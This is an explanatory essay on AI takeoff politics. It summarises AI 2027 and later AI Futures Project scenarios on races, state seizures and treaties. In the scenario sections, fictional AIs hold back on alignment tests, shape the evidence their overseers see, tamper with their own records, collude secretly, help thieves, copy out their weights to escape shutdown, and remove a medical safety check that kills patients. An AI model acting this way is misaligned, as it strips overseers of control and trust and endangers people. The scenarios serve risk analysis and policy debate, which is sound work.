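# Rapid AI progress, political crisis and unilateral action in takeoff scenarios

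## How the speed of AI progress becomes a political problem

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts many years. It starts near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and ends at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last, but a fast one could be over before legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations, which need months or years, finished anything. For this reason, forecasters, think tanks and government offices have tried to work out what states and AI companies would do during a takeoff.

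AI progress should speed up as AI does more of the work of AI research, which includes writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. An AI that does some of this well helps researchers build the next AI sooner, and that AI can do more of the work. If each round of improvement speeds up the next, the result is an intelligence explosion. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) focuses on an explosion driven by software, because a better algorithm can be used in the next training run almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

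Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the loop with a progress multiplier. This is how many times faster the leading AI company would make algorithmic progress with AI help than without it, if it could not add much computing power (compute). If one week with AI yields as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. They estimate a multiplier of 5 for an AI that outdoes the best human coder, 25 for one that outdoes the best human AI researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence. They concede that these estimates are largely intuitive, and they replaced the underlying model in December 2025. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, another forecast, puts their speed towards the fast end of its own range. A multiplier of 5 or 10 is enough for the political argument.

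Claims about acceleration use different measures. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts compute and algorithms together, so a threefold acceleration means that what used to be a year's progress takes four months. Counting algorithms alone gives a larger multiplier for the same events.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose one company is three months ahead of another when it builds an AI that multiplies its rate of progress by ten. When the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. Both companies then move at ten times the old pace, and the gap stays the same size. In general, a lead of L calendar months at multiplier m is worth about L × m months of progress at the old pace.

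The same multiplication applies to laws. If a legislature takes a year to pass one and m is 10, AI will have made ten years of progress at the old pace by the time the law passes.

| Multiplier | Value of a three-month lead, in old-pace months | Progress while a law takes one year to pass, in old-pace years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 |

The lead is still three months in calendar time, so a leader that stops for three months to check whether its AI is safe loses all of it, at both m = 1 and m = 10. But those three months represent more capability when m is higher, so the leader gives up more by stopping, and the follower has more to fear if the leader doesn't stop.

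A large enough lead in AI becomes a decisive strategic advantage, which means its holder could overpower all rivals combined. In its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, counts a lead as decisive if the AI can undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by greatly improving missile defence or by hacking military sites. A state that expects its rival to gain this advantage has a reason to act while it still can.

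L × m is a simplification that usually overstates the lead, partly because faster research doesn't make compute grow faster. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which takes its numbers from the takeoff forecast, assumes that half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute. Compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The three-month lead is then worth about 15 months of normal progress, and the law comes five years late by the same measure. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, which limits how much extra talent helps. In *Why America Wins* (2025), a post from the AI Futures Project (the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*), a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster.

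Progress can also reach a limit. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human research, and that AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it reached a plateau. By L × m, a three-month lead would be worth 25 years of progress at the human rate, but only five to ten years of progress would remain, and the follower would reach the same plateau three months after the leader.

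Theft can also cut L to almost nothing in a day, because the trained model is a file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. Ideas also leak without theft. The AI Futures Project points to published papers, researchers who change employers, and what a company can learn by questioning a competitor's AI. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a rival can replicate an AI advance in months or even weeks, while earlier technologies took years or decades.

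A rival that copies the leader still needs chips to run what it has copied. If it has too few, it will get a lower multiplier than the leader did, and the gap between them will widen beyond L × m. Even when copying narrows the gap between rivals, it doesn't help the legislature keep up, so the law falls behind all of them.

### Who can act alone

When waiting for agreement means losing years of progress, acting without it becomes tempting. In unilateral action, one government, company or group takes a step that affects everyone without getting the others' consent. These steps differ in who takes them and whom they target.

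A government can use law and force against its own companies: it can order one to stop, direct its work or take it over. It has no such authority over a rival state, where its options are espionage, hacking, sabotage and, at the extreme, military attack. A company has the models and can race ahead or conceal what it has built, possibly without needing anyone's permission, because the work goes on inside its own data centres. It can also stop alone, but then it loses its lead and its competitors can carry on. A small group inside a company or a government could use the AI to seize power over its own institution as well as everyone else.

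The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes a US company whose AI speeds up its research fiftyfold, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company cannot tell whether its AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If the company keeps using the AI, it may lose control of it, and if it shuts the AI down, it loses its lead. Multiplying two months by fifty gives more than eight years of progress at the earlier pace, so a government on either side would have strong reasons to interfere with whatever the company decided.

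A country with the lead still has to decide what to do with it. The same post quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what a United States with a one-year lead in AGI would do in that year: hack the Chinese programmes, seek approval for air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth until the lead expired? Anyone whose argument relies on a decisive strategic advantage must assume that its holder would be willing to use it.

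### The unilateralist's curse

Any of this can go wrong even if everyone means well. When any one actor can take a step that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the actor who is most optimistic about it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone.

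Suppose the step is harmful, and each of n actors wrongly judges it worth taking with probability p. If their errors are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one takes the step with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1, that is 41% with five actors and 88% with twenty.

The paper derives p from a model of honest error. Each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus random noise, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the step is clearly bad, with a true value of −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. Adding people to a group tends to improve its average estimate, but it pushes the highest estimate further above the true value.

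The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block a good initiative. If a pause in AI development helps only when all five leading developers join, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 41% of the time. Neither version applies to a company that stops alone, because its decision neither binds the other developers nor prevents them from doing anything.

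The 41% figure assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but AI companies read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they may well be wrong together. If their errors coincide completely, the chance that someone acts falls back to 10%, and if no two of them ever err at once, it rises to 50%. A race undermines the assumption further, because one actor's step changes the others' reasons for acting. A company that would have held back may go ahead once it suspects that a competitor has, which raises p itself. The model also assumes that all the actors aim at the common good, but not everyone in a race does. A government afraid of defeat might take a step that it knew to be harmful on the whole.

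Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in such situations should be less willing to act alone. Actors can pool their information, vote, or defer to an existing institution. They can also require a higher estimated value before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, two actors who cannot communicate should each require 0.54, and four should each require 1. National law helps only within a country, because the nation with the most favourable view of the step is still the most likely to permit it.

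Collective restraint has worked before. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt recombinant DNA research, and the halt held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. If progress were 10 times faster, those seven or eight months would bring about six years of progress at the original pace.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often contains the problem. For instance, a researcher can safely advance a doubtful drug candidate because later tests are meant to catch dangerous ones. He expects the curse to be a problem where such protection is missing: with small risks of extreme harm, in under-regulated areas and with new technologies. He wrote that future AI fits all three descriptions.

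A more hostile reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues had raised this point themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failed defiance, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse was a useful correction. The objection has force for leaks and scientific heresies but much less for irreversible steps, because history contains few of those to learn from.

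### What a scenario forecast can show

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so much of the thinking about how governments and companies would behave in one takes the form of scenario forecasts. These are concrete, dated stories that each follow one of many possible paths. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and asking what would happen in each successive period until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, and repeated this many times. They also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies and follow the interests of their roles.

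A story like this will almost certainly not come true in full. If it has ten turning points, and each is 80% likely given those before it, the full sequence has an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, recalled in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team had given one particular detail perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict. The team also thought that the jump in ability they place in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. One wrong detail therefore refutes very little, and criticism is more useful when it addresses a step on which the outcome depends, such as the length of the lead, the multiplier or the security of the weights.

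*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns this into a test for policy proposals. Anyone proposing a policy should write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its own interests. An international agreement on AI safety, for example, looks weaker once its proposer has to explain why countries that were racing the day before wouldn't look for ways out of it.

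The AI Futures Project found an oversight in its draft of a later scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before either had an AI that outperformed human coders. Such a deal would be much harder to make robust without technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist. The writers added an earlier crash programme to build it and changed their present-day policy priorities.

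A commenter on the post objected that leaders act from ego and whim, so a scenario in which everyone follows their interests may mislead. The post partly allows for this, since it accepts that actors can fail to serve their own interests if the scenario explains why. Explaining why makes the assumption explicit, but does little to help predict what an impulsive president will do.

Scenario writing has a drawback that its advocates admit. A scenario presents near-certain events and guesses with the same assurance, and people tend to rate an event as likelier once they can picture it in detail. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more prone to anchor on a first estimate when they work from a single scenario. The usual precaution is to write several. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science, the British government's science office, combines six uncertainties in different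 ways to produce five contrasting futures, and it expects the real one to contain elements of each.

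## AI 2027: one leading company and a race with China

In *AI 2027*, a lead of a few months sets off a political crisis that lasts less than a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario in April 2025. To avoid singling out a real company, they invented OpenBrain, an American developer three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain's models progress from Agent-1 in late 2025 to Agent-5 two years later, and each does more of the research that produces its successor.

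Research moves so fast that a small number of people in Washington, in Beijing and at OpenBrain repeatedly have to make decisions. They nearly always choose the option that keeps the race going, usually for reasons that would seem sensible at the time.

### Theft, clearances and a late plea for regulation

In mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain, the Chinese leadership commits itself to AI and begins to nationalise the country's AI research. Companies share their findings, the best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by DeepCent, and most new chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence also plans to steal OpenBrain's weights, but it may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership decides to wait for a better model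 instead of stealing Agent-1 now, although the better model may be harder to steal.

In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain doesn't release it, and only about 200 employees, 50 officials and several Chinese spies know what it can do. A month later OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, the only body that could still stop the company.

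Someone in the administration suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and a staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. The president listens to advisers from the tech industry, who warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He puts off the decision and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

The same month, Chinese operatives use an insider's administrator credentials to steal a copy of Agent-2. They take 4% of the file from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent. But 40% of China's AI compute is now at the Tianwan site, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

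Nationalising OpenBrain in February would probably have come too late to prevent the theft. The delay has more effect on later events, because the company's executives stay in charge of the project while the government takes responsibility for guarding it. Military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team, and by May everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions. So do people sympathetic to AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. Losing these workers barely slows OpenBrain, since AI already does most of the work, but one spy remains at the company despite the tighter security.

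America's allies learn almost nothing. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, and it hasn't released its best models. The promise would have covered every important model in 2024, but it covers none once the most important use of AI is inside the company.

In July the trailing American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They see that they can no longer compete and ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has already won over the president. It announces that it has built AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3, which outperforms everything its competitors have. The public dislikes the company (25% approve and 60% disapprove), but this has no effect yet.

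The trailing companies' timing is realistic. A company that still hopes to win has little reason to ask for limits on the winner, and by the time it gives up, the winner has better access to the president than it does.

### August 2027: plans for seizure, war and a treaty

By August, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and a progress multiplier of 25. DeepCent has 10% of the compute and a multiplier of 10, and is two months behind. Each month, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress that would have taken 25 months at the old pace, while DeepCent makes 10 months' worth, so the algorithmic gap widens by 15 months' worth. The overall gap, which also includes compute, widens by about half as much.

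The lag in calendar time grows far more slowly. In August, DeepCent is roughly where OpenBrain was in June, when OpenBrain's multiplier was 10. DeepCent has half as much compute and can't quite keep up, so if OpenBrain keeps racing, DeepCent is three months behind by November.

White House officials now take seriously the possibility that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack. They tighten chip export controls and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, and the wiretaps expose the last Chinese spy. They also give limited access to Agent-3 to their allies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to build goodwill in case of a conflict.

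The administration prepares two plans in case it starts to lose its lead. It could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The administration also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

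Chinese leaders discuss their options more urgently. The doves want to try again to steal the weights, perhaps by sending people into a data centre. The hawks want to move against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of the AI chips that American companies use.

Diplomats in Washington also consider an arms control treaty. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But the administration prefers to extend its lead, and China's overtures fail. China has good reason to want a treaty because it is behind, but the United States sees little reason to agree to one for the same reason. An agreement would be easier if neither side knew who was ahead, or if the leader feared its own AI as much as it feared its rival.

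### The leak and the vote

Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it multiply OpenBrain's rate of progress by 50. It is also misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find indirect evidence of the misalignment. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as though it had been holding back, and tools that read its internal activity detect thoughts of deception where there should be none. The researchers write a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

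In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders demand a pause, as do India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after intense protests by employees. Instead it expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees.

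The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage DeepCent or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes a compromise: keep Agent-4 running at almost full speed, with more safety training and monitoring.

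The scenario then splits on the committee's vote. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other 6–4 to slow down, so the endings differ by two people's votes. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials, who make the decision, would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

### Who holds power after the vote

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and by November OpenBrain is using Agent-5 throughout the company. Agent-5 arranges the evidence the committee sees, and the committee gives it more autonomy. China, now desperate, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why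 stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

The president and the committee keep their positions, but by mid-2028 they almost always do what Agent-5 recommends. The Chinese AI, also misaligned, secretly makes a deal with Agent-5. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a successor that the AIs design together, and both governments accept. The successor serves the two AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

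If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers and cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. The copies contradict each other when questioned separately, and the evidence becomes strong enough to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can check, but it speeds up progress only 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold that Agent-4 had reached. The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's two-month lead, and DeepCent has caught up by December.

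After losing its lead, the United States rebuilds it by concentrating chips at OpenBrain. In November, following a plan made in August, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. American cyberattacks, which failed a year earlier, now slow the Chinese project by 40%.

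In AI 2027, the seizure depends on the consent of the trailing companies' heads, who accept token payments and don't sue. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership. AI 2027 concedes that the transfer would be a political and legal nightmare if they resisted. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the AI's written principles, and each can read everyone else's exchanges with the AI.

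Even in this ending, the president first tries to defeat China outright. The two countries agree to a treaty only in July 2028, after the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government in a bargain with the American AI. The vice president wins the election in November, and two years later AI-assisted protests bring down the Chinese Communist Party. Most countries join a world government that the United States controls.

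The committee holds ultimate power because the AI obeys it. The committee lets both parties use AI on similar terms in the 2028 election, but nobody outside it could have forced it to. Kokotajlo and colleagues think its members would eventually have to hand this power to democratic institutions or use it to end democracy, and that they would probably have decided which among themselves in 2028. AI 2027 calls the slowdown better than the race but doesn't recommend it as a plan, and admits it relies on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers can align AI.

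The vote separates the two endings, but a vote to slow down wouldn't have been enough on its own. A company that slowed down without the Defense Production Act would have fallen behind DeepCent, and Safer-1 could have turned out as dangerous as Agent-4. Congress and the courts decide nothing important in either ending.

### One leader, one president

The scenario depends on one company being far enough ahead that its choices determine the outcome. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, accepts most of the rest of the scenario. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he agrees that humanity is likely to lose control of AI, most probably in 2028. But he thinks it is very wrong to assume a single front-runner with everyone else at least three months behind. The real companies are close together, and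 Harms expects them to stay close because the leader's progress makes it easier for others to follow, and researchers who change employers take ideas with them.

*AI 2027* predicts that the gaps will widen once the leading company keeps its best AI for its own use. That follows from the multiplier if the company's ideas don't leak. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply to critics of its treatment of China, makes this harder to believe. It describes AI companies as constantly taking each other's algorithmic advances, which keeps them within about a year of one another. A gap of three to nine months is consistent with that, but it won't widen much unless the leaks slow down.

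If several companies were tied for the lead, a 6–4 vote at OpenBrain to slow down would bind only OpenBrain, and the others could continue. The chance that all of them voted the same way would shrink with each additional company. A later, separate scenario by the same writers covers a tie between several companies.

The president's loyalty to OpenBrain matters almost as much as the company's lead. He follows his tech advisers in February, ignores the trailing companies in July and, in the race ending, turns down China's offer in November. None of this is implausible, but a president facing voters who dislike AI would also have reasons to act against the most unpopular AI company. In the scenario, the White House tries to placate these voters with job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a booming stock market.

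Kokotajlo and colleagues dismiss Congress and the courts in a footnote as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. At its September pace, OpenBrain would make 25 years' worth of algorithmic progress during a six-month lawsuit. But a judge can suspend a government order within days, before a final ruling. This power matters in the scenario itself, where the president buys off the heads of the trailing companies because their lawsuits could have delayed the transfer of their compute. The courts are therefore stronger than the footnote suggests, at least when someone with good lawyers has a reason to sue, though the people with the best reason to sue OpenBrain don't know what it is doing.

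### Secrecy and the allies

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* expects frontier AI abilities to become public, because AI companies have to sell their models to pay for research. The reviewer sees the companies turning into ordinary technology firms that release products faster than before. Governments kept in the dark would also find the secrecy alarming and destabilising, which gives a great power some reason to avoid it.

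Even a company that sells its models can leave the public far behind. The AI Futures Project points out that the public already sees new abilities months after the companies do. At a multiplier of 10, a three-month delay before release leaves the public behind by what used to be 30 months of progress, even if the company is no more secretive than before. To keep outsiders as well informed as they were, companies would have to shorten the delay by at least as large a factor as progress speeds up.

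The review is more persuasive when it argues that other countries have only a minor role in the scenario. They discover in October 2027 that Washington has placated them with obsolete models, express outrage, and achieve nothing. Yet *Why America Wins* stresses that the best chips come from Taiwan, and that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce them. Both places are within the American sphere of influence, but a government that could delay the next generation of chips has more leverage than a summit would give it. Kokotajlo and colleagues never explore what the Dutch or the Taiwanese would ask for.

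### A China close enough to fear

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. *Why America Wins* bases its reply on compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects little change through 2027. Export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%, and public reports put their 2025 spending on AI chips at about a quarter of what American companies spend.

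In the scenario, the United States has five times China's compute but leads by only three to six months, because American chips are split among several companies. Google, probably the richest in compute, has about 15% of the world total and OpenAI has 5–10%. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has barely 1%. If Beijing gathers two thirds of China's chips into a single project, that project has 10% of the world total, compared with perhaps 15–20% for the leading American company.

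The AI Futures Project calls China's centralisation a conservative assumption, since a less centralised China would lag further behind. The assumption is conservative about who wins, but it also makes the race more dangerous. If DeepCent still had 1% of the world's compute in October 2027, OpenBrain could stop for months without losing its lead, and the committee would have little reason to keep using an AI it distrusted. The crisis depends on China centralising within about a year while the United States doesn't centralise until it is almost too late.

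China's engineers and power plants matter less in this account. The United States can probably find enough electricity by 2027 or 2028, and even if China had two to four times as much research talent, a shortage of chips for experiments would limit its progress. But the AI Futures Project accepts that a takeoff in the 2030s would favour China. The project expects the American lead to fall to nearly nothing by 2030 if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 and beyond. The project estimates that this would cost a few hundred million dollars, while the agency responsible had a budget of only $200 million.

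### Would leaders really behave like this?

A reviewer in Inference Magazine finds the scenario's leaders too reckless. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee is jubilant at the prospect of beating China, and in the slowdown ending, the president decides to pursue victory and hopes China won't go to war. The reviewer argues that great powers don't think this way. They want to preserve a balance, because a state that seems about to escape nuclear deterrence invites an attack even if it doesn't intend to use its advantage. The reviewer recalls that Bertrand Russell once wanted the United States to threaten or even start a war before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and suggests the world was lucky that nobody followed his advice.

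The criticism fits the slowdown ending better than the race ending. In August 2027, the officials are as grim as at the worst moments of the Cold War, much as the reviewer would expect. By the time the committee celebrates in the race ending, Agent-5 has been choosing what the committee sees for weeks, so the AI is partly responsible for the committee's recklessness. In the slowdown ending, the AI is honest and offers a compromise with China as one of three options. The president still chooses to race hard, and the scenario gives him little motive beyond the hope of winning.

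A race also depends on AI greatly speeding up research, and the reviewer doubts this too. AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a larger one, and each test uses scarce chips. The reviewer therefore expects that automating the coding would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 3. *AI 2027* has it speeding up algorithmic progress fourfold in March 2027. With the reviewer's figures, a two-month lead would be worth about two and a half to six months of progress at the old pace, instead of eight. The lead would still matter, but a government would have less reason to bomb a rival over it.

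One reader of the review worried less about recklessness than about misunderstanding, because leaders who would never gamble on victory might still attack if they thought the other side was about to. The reviewer similarly allows that believing AI could bring a decisive advantage might be enough to start an arms race, whether or not the multipliers are real.

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in the review, thinks the scenario could encourage the belief. She argues that its writers make a frightening outcome more likely by making it seem unavoidable and burying the points at which people could change it. The writers say they wrote it partly to draw out criticism and would be happiest if both countries stopped racing. An official who reads only the race ending could still easily conclude that China must not be allowed to catch up, even though the October vote shows that a few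 people could have chosen otherwise.

### How the predictions have fared

At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to arrive, but their medians were later because it could easily arrive decades after 2027 and hardly more than a year or two before. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo later gave 2029 as his own median and 2032 as the rest of the team's.

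*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), which Lifland and Kokotajlo published in February and updated in July, compared the scenario with actual events. It found that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. If that ratio held for the rest of the story, the committee's vote would come about 46 months after the scenario's publication instead of 30, in February 2029. A different president would have taken office a month earlier, so the official who had spent two years building ties with OpenBrain might no longer be there to protect it. China would also have had more time to make its own chips.

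The graders scored the uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, at 17%, much worse than the average across measures. In a reply at Second Thoughts, a blog that had run its own check of the scenario, they said the low score was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the uplift's size, and less because the uplift was growing slowly. The revision still matters for the politics, because the advantage a lead gives depends on the size of the uplift.

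Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario's predictions, according to the same reply. Inference Magazine had called the analysis behind those predictions "very flimsy", but the results so far favor AI 2027 over that criticism. Revenue matters because it pays for the compute that the rest of the scenario depends on.

None of these figures measures how governments behave, and the dates for most of the scenario's political events haven't arrived yet. The theft, the clearances and the strike plans are all set in 2027. For 2026, the scenario predicts a Chinese drive to nationalise AI research, an anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington, and a quiet contract between OpenBrain and the Defense Department. The US government is OpenBrain's customer that year, and it doesn't shut down an American AI project until November 2027. An actual US order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026,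 17 months before the scenario's first shutdown.

Kokotajlo's previous scenario, written in 2021, also expected the US government to act later than it did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that scenario remarkably accurate, but lists among its errors that it expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, when the restrictions came in late 2022. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in both the government acted more than a year sooner than forecast, and *AI 2027* reaches its October vote only because the government keeps putting off a decision.

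## Two later scenarios: several companies tied, and a planned delay to 2040

*AI 2027* assumes that one company has a comfortable lead. In its slowdown ending, it also assumes that this company's misaligned AI does nothing to stop people from shutting it down. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario that drops both assumptions. Six months later the group published a plan, also written as a story, for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

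### Three companies within a month of each other

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain enters 2027 only one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. DeepCent, the Chinese company, is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal Agent-2 from OpenBrain. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three American companies. The companies accept this but keep racing, because any that slowed down would lose to the other two.

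OpenBrain and NeuroMorph switch to models that reason in a form people can't read, which is more efficient than reasoning in text. Elaris tries this too, but finds that it makes its model's misbehavior harder to catch. It values its reputation for reliability, so it goes back to readable reasoning and starts to fall behind.

The companies also compete for customers and investors, so they release powerful models early. In the spring a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the system faster, although it knows this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. People are already angry about unemployment, and protests follow. Congress, which decides nothing important in *AI 2027*, passes a law that requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for security testing. It also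 spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI.

By August, NeuroMorph uses 9% of its compute for safety, Elaris 7% and OpenBrain 3%. NeuroMorph's research helps Elaris build Elara-3, which reasons efficiently without the earlier misbehaviour. But OpenBrain's lead is growing, and in September it builds Agent-4, which is misaligned and expects its developers to find out. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, and it uses that position to let the next Chinese theft succeed and to hide the evidence. At DeepCent, it secretly allies with the company's own misaligned AI, later called Deep-2.

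On 10 October a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment. Elaris and NeuroMorph, which had already discussed a merger, combine. The president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other under the Energy Department's supervision. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so the results are ambiguous, but officials judge that it is probably misaligned. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and lets Elara-3 keep running under strict controls.

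In early November, American intelligence discovers that China has pulled ahead but doesn't know that Agent-4 is the reason. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. In *AI 2027*, he used the same law to strengthen OpenBrain.

### How the AIs reach a bargain

Before DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, the AI sends its weights to computers around the world. On 5 November it publishes them and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells the leaders that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up.

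The US government threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4. It also offers 15% of America's AI compute, with access to Elara-3, to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies get limited votes on the committee that oversees Elaris, including on anything that could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin to use Agent-4.

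In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained its lead and is tempted to ignore the warnings. Elara-3 advises restraint, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the hostility and don't fear retaliation as people do.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 control many weapons, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They expect Elara-3 to surpass them soon, so their bargaining position is strongest now. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 accepts the smaller share, despite being on the stronger side, because it wants to avoid mass death and the risk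 of losing everything.

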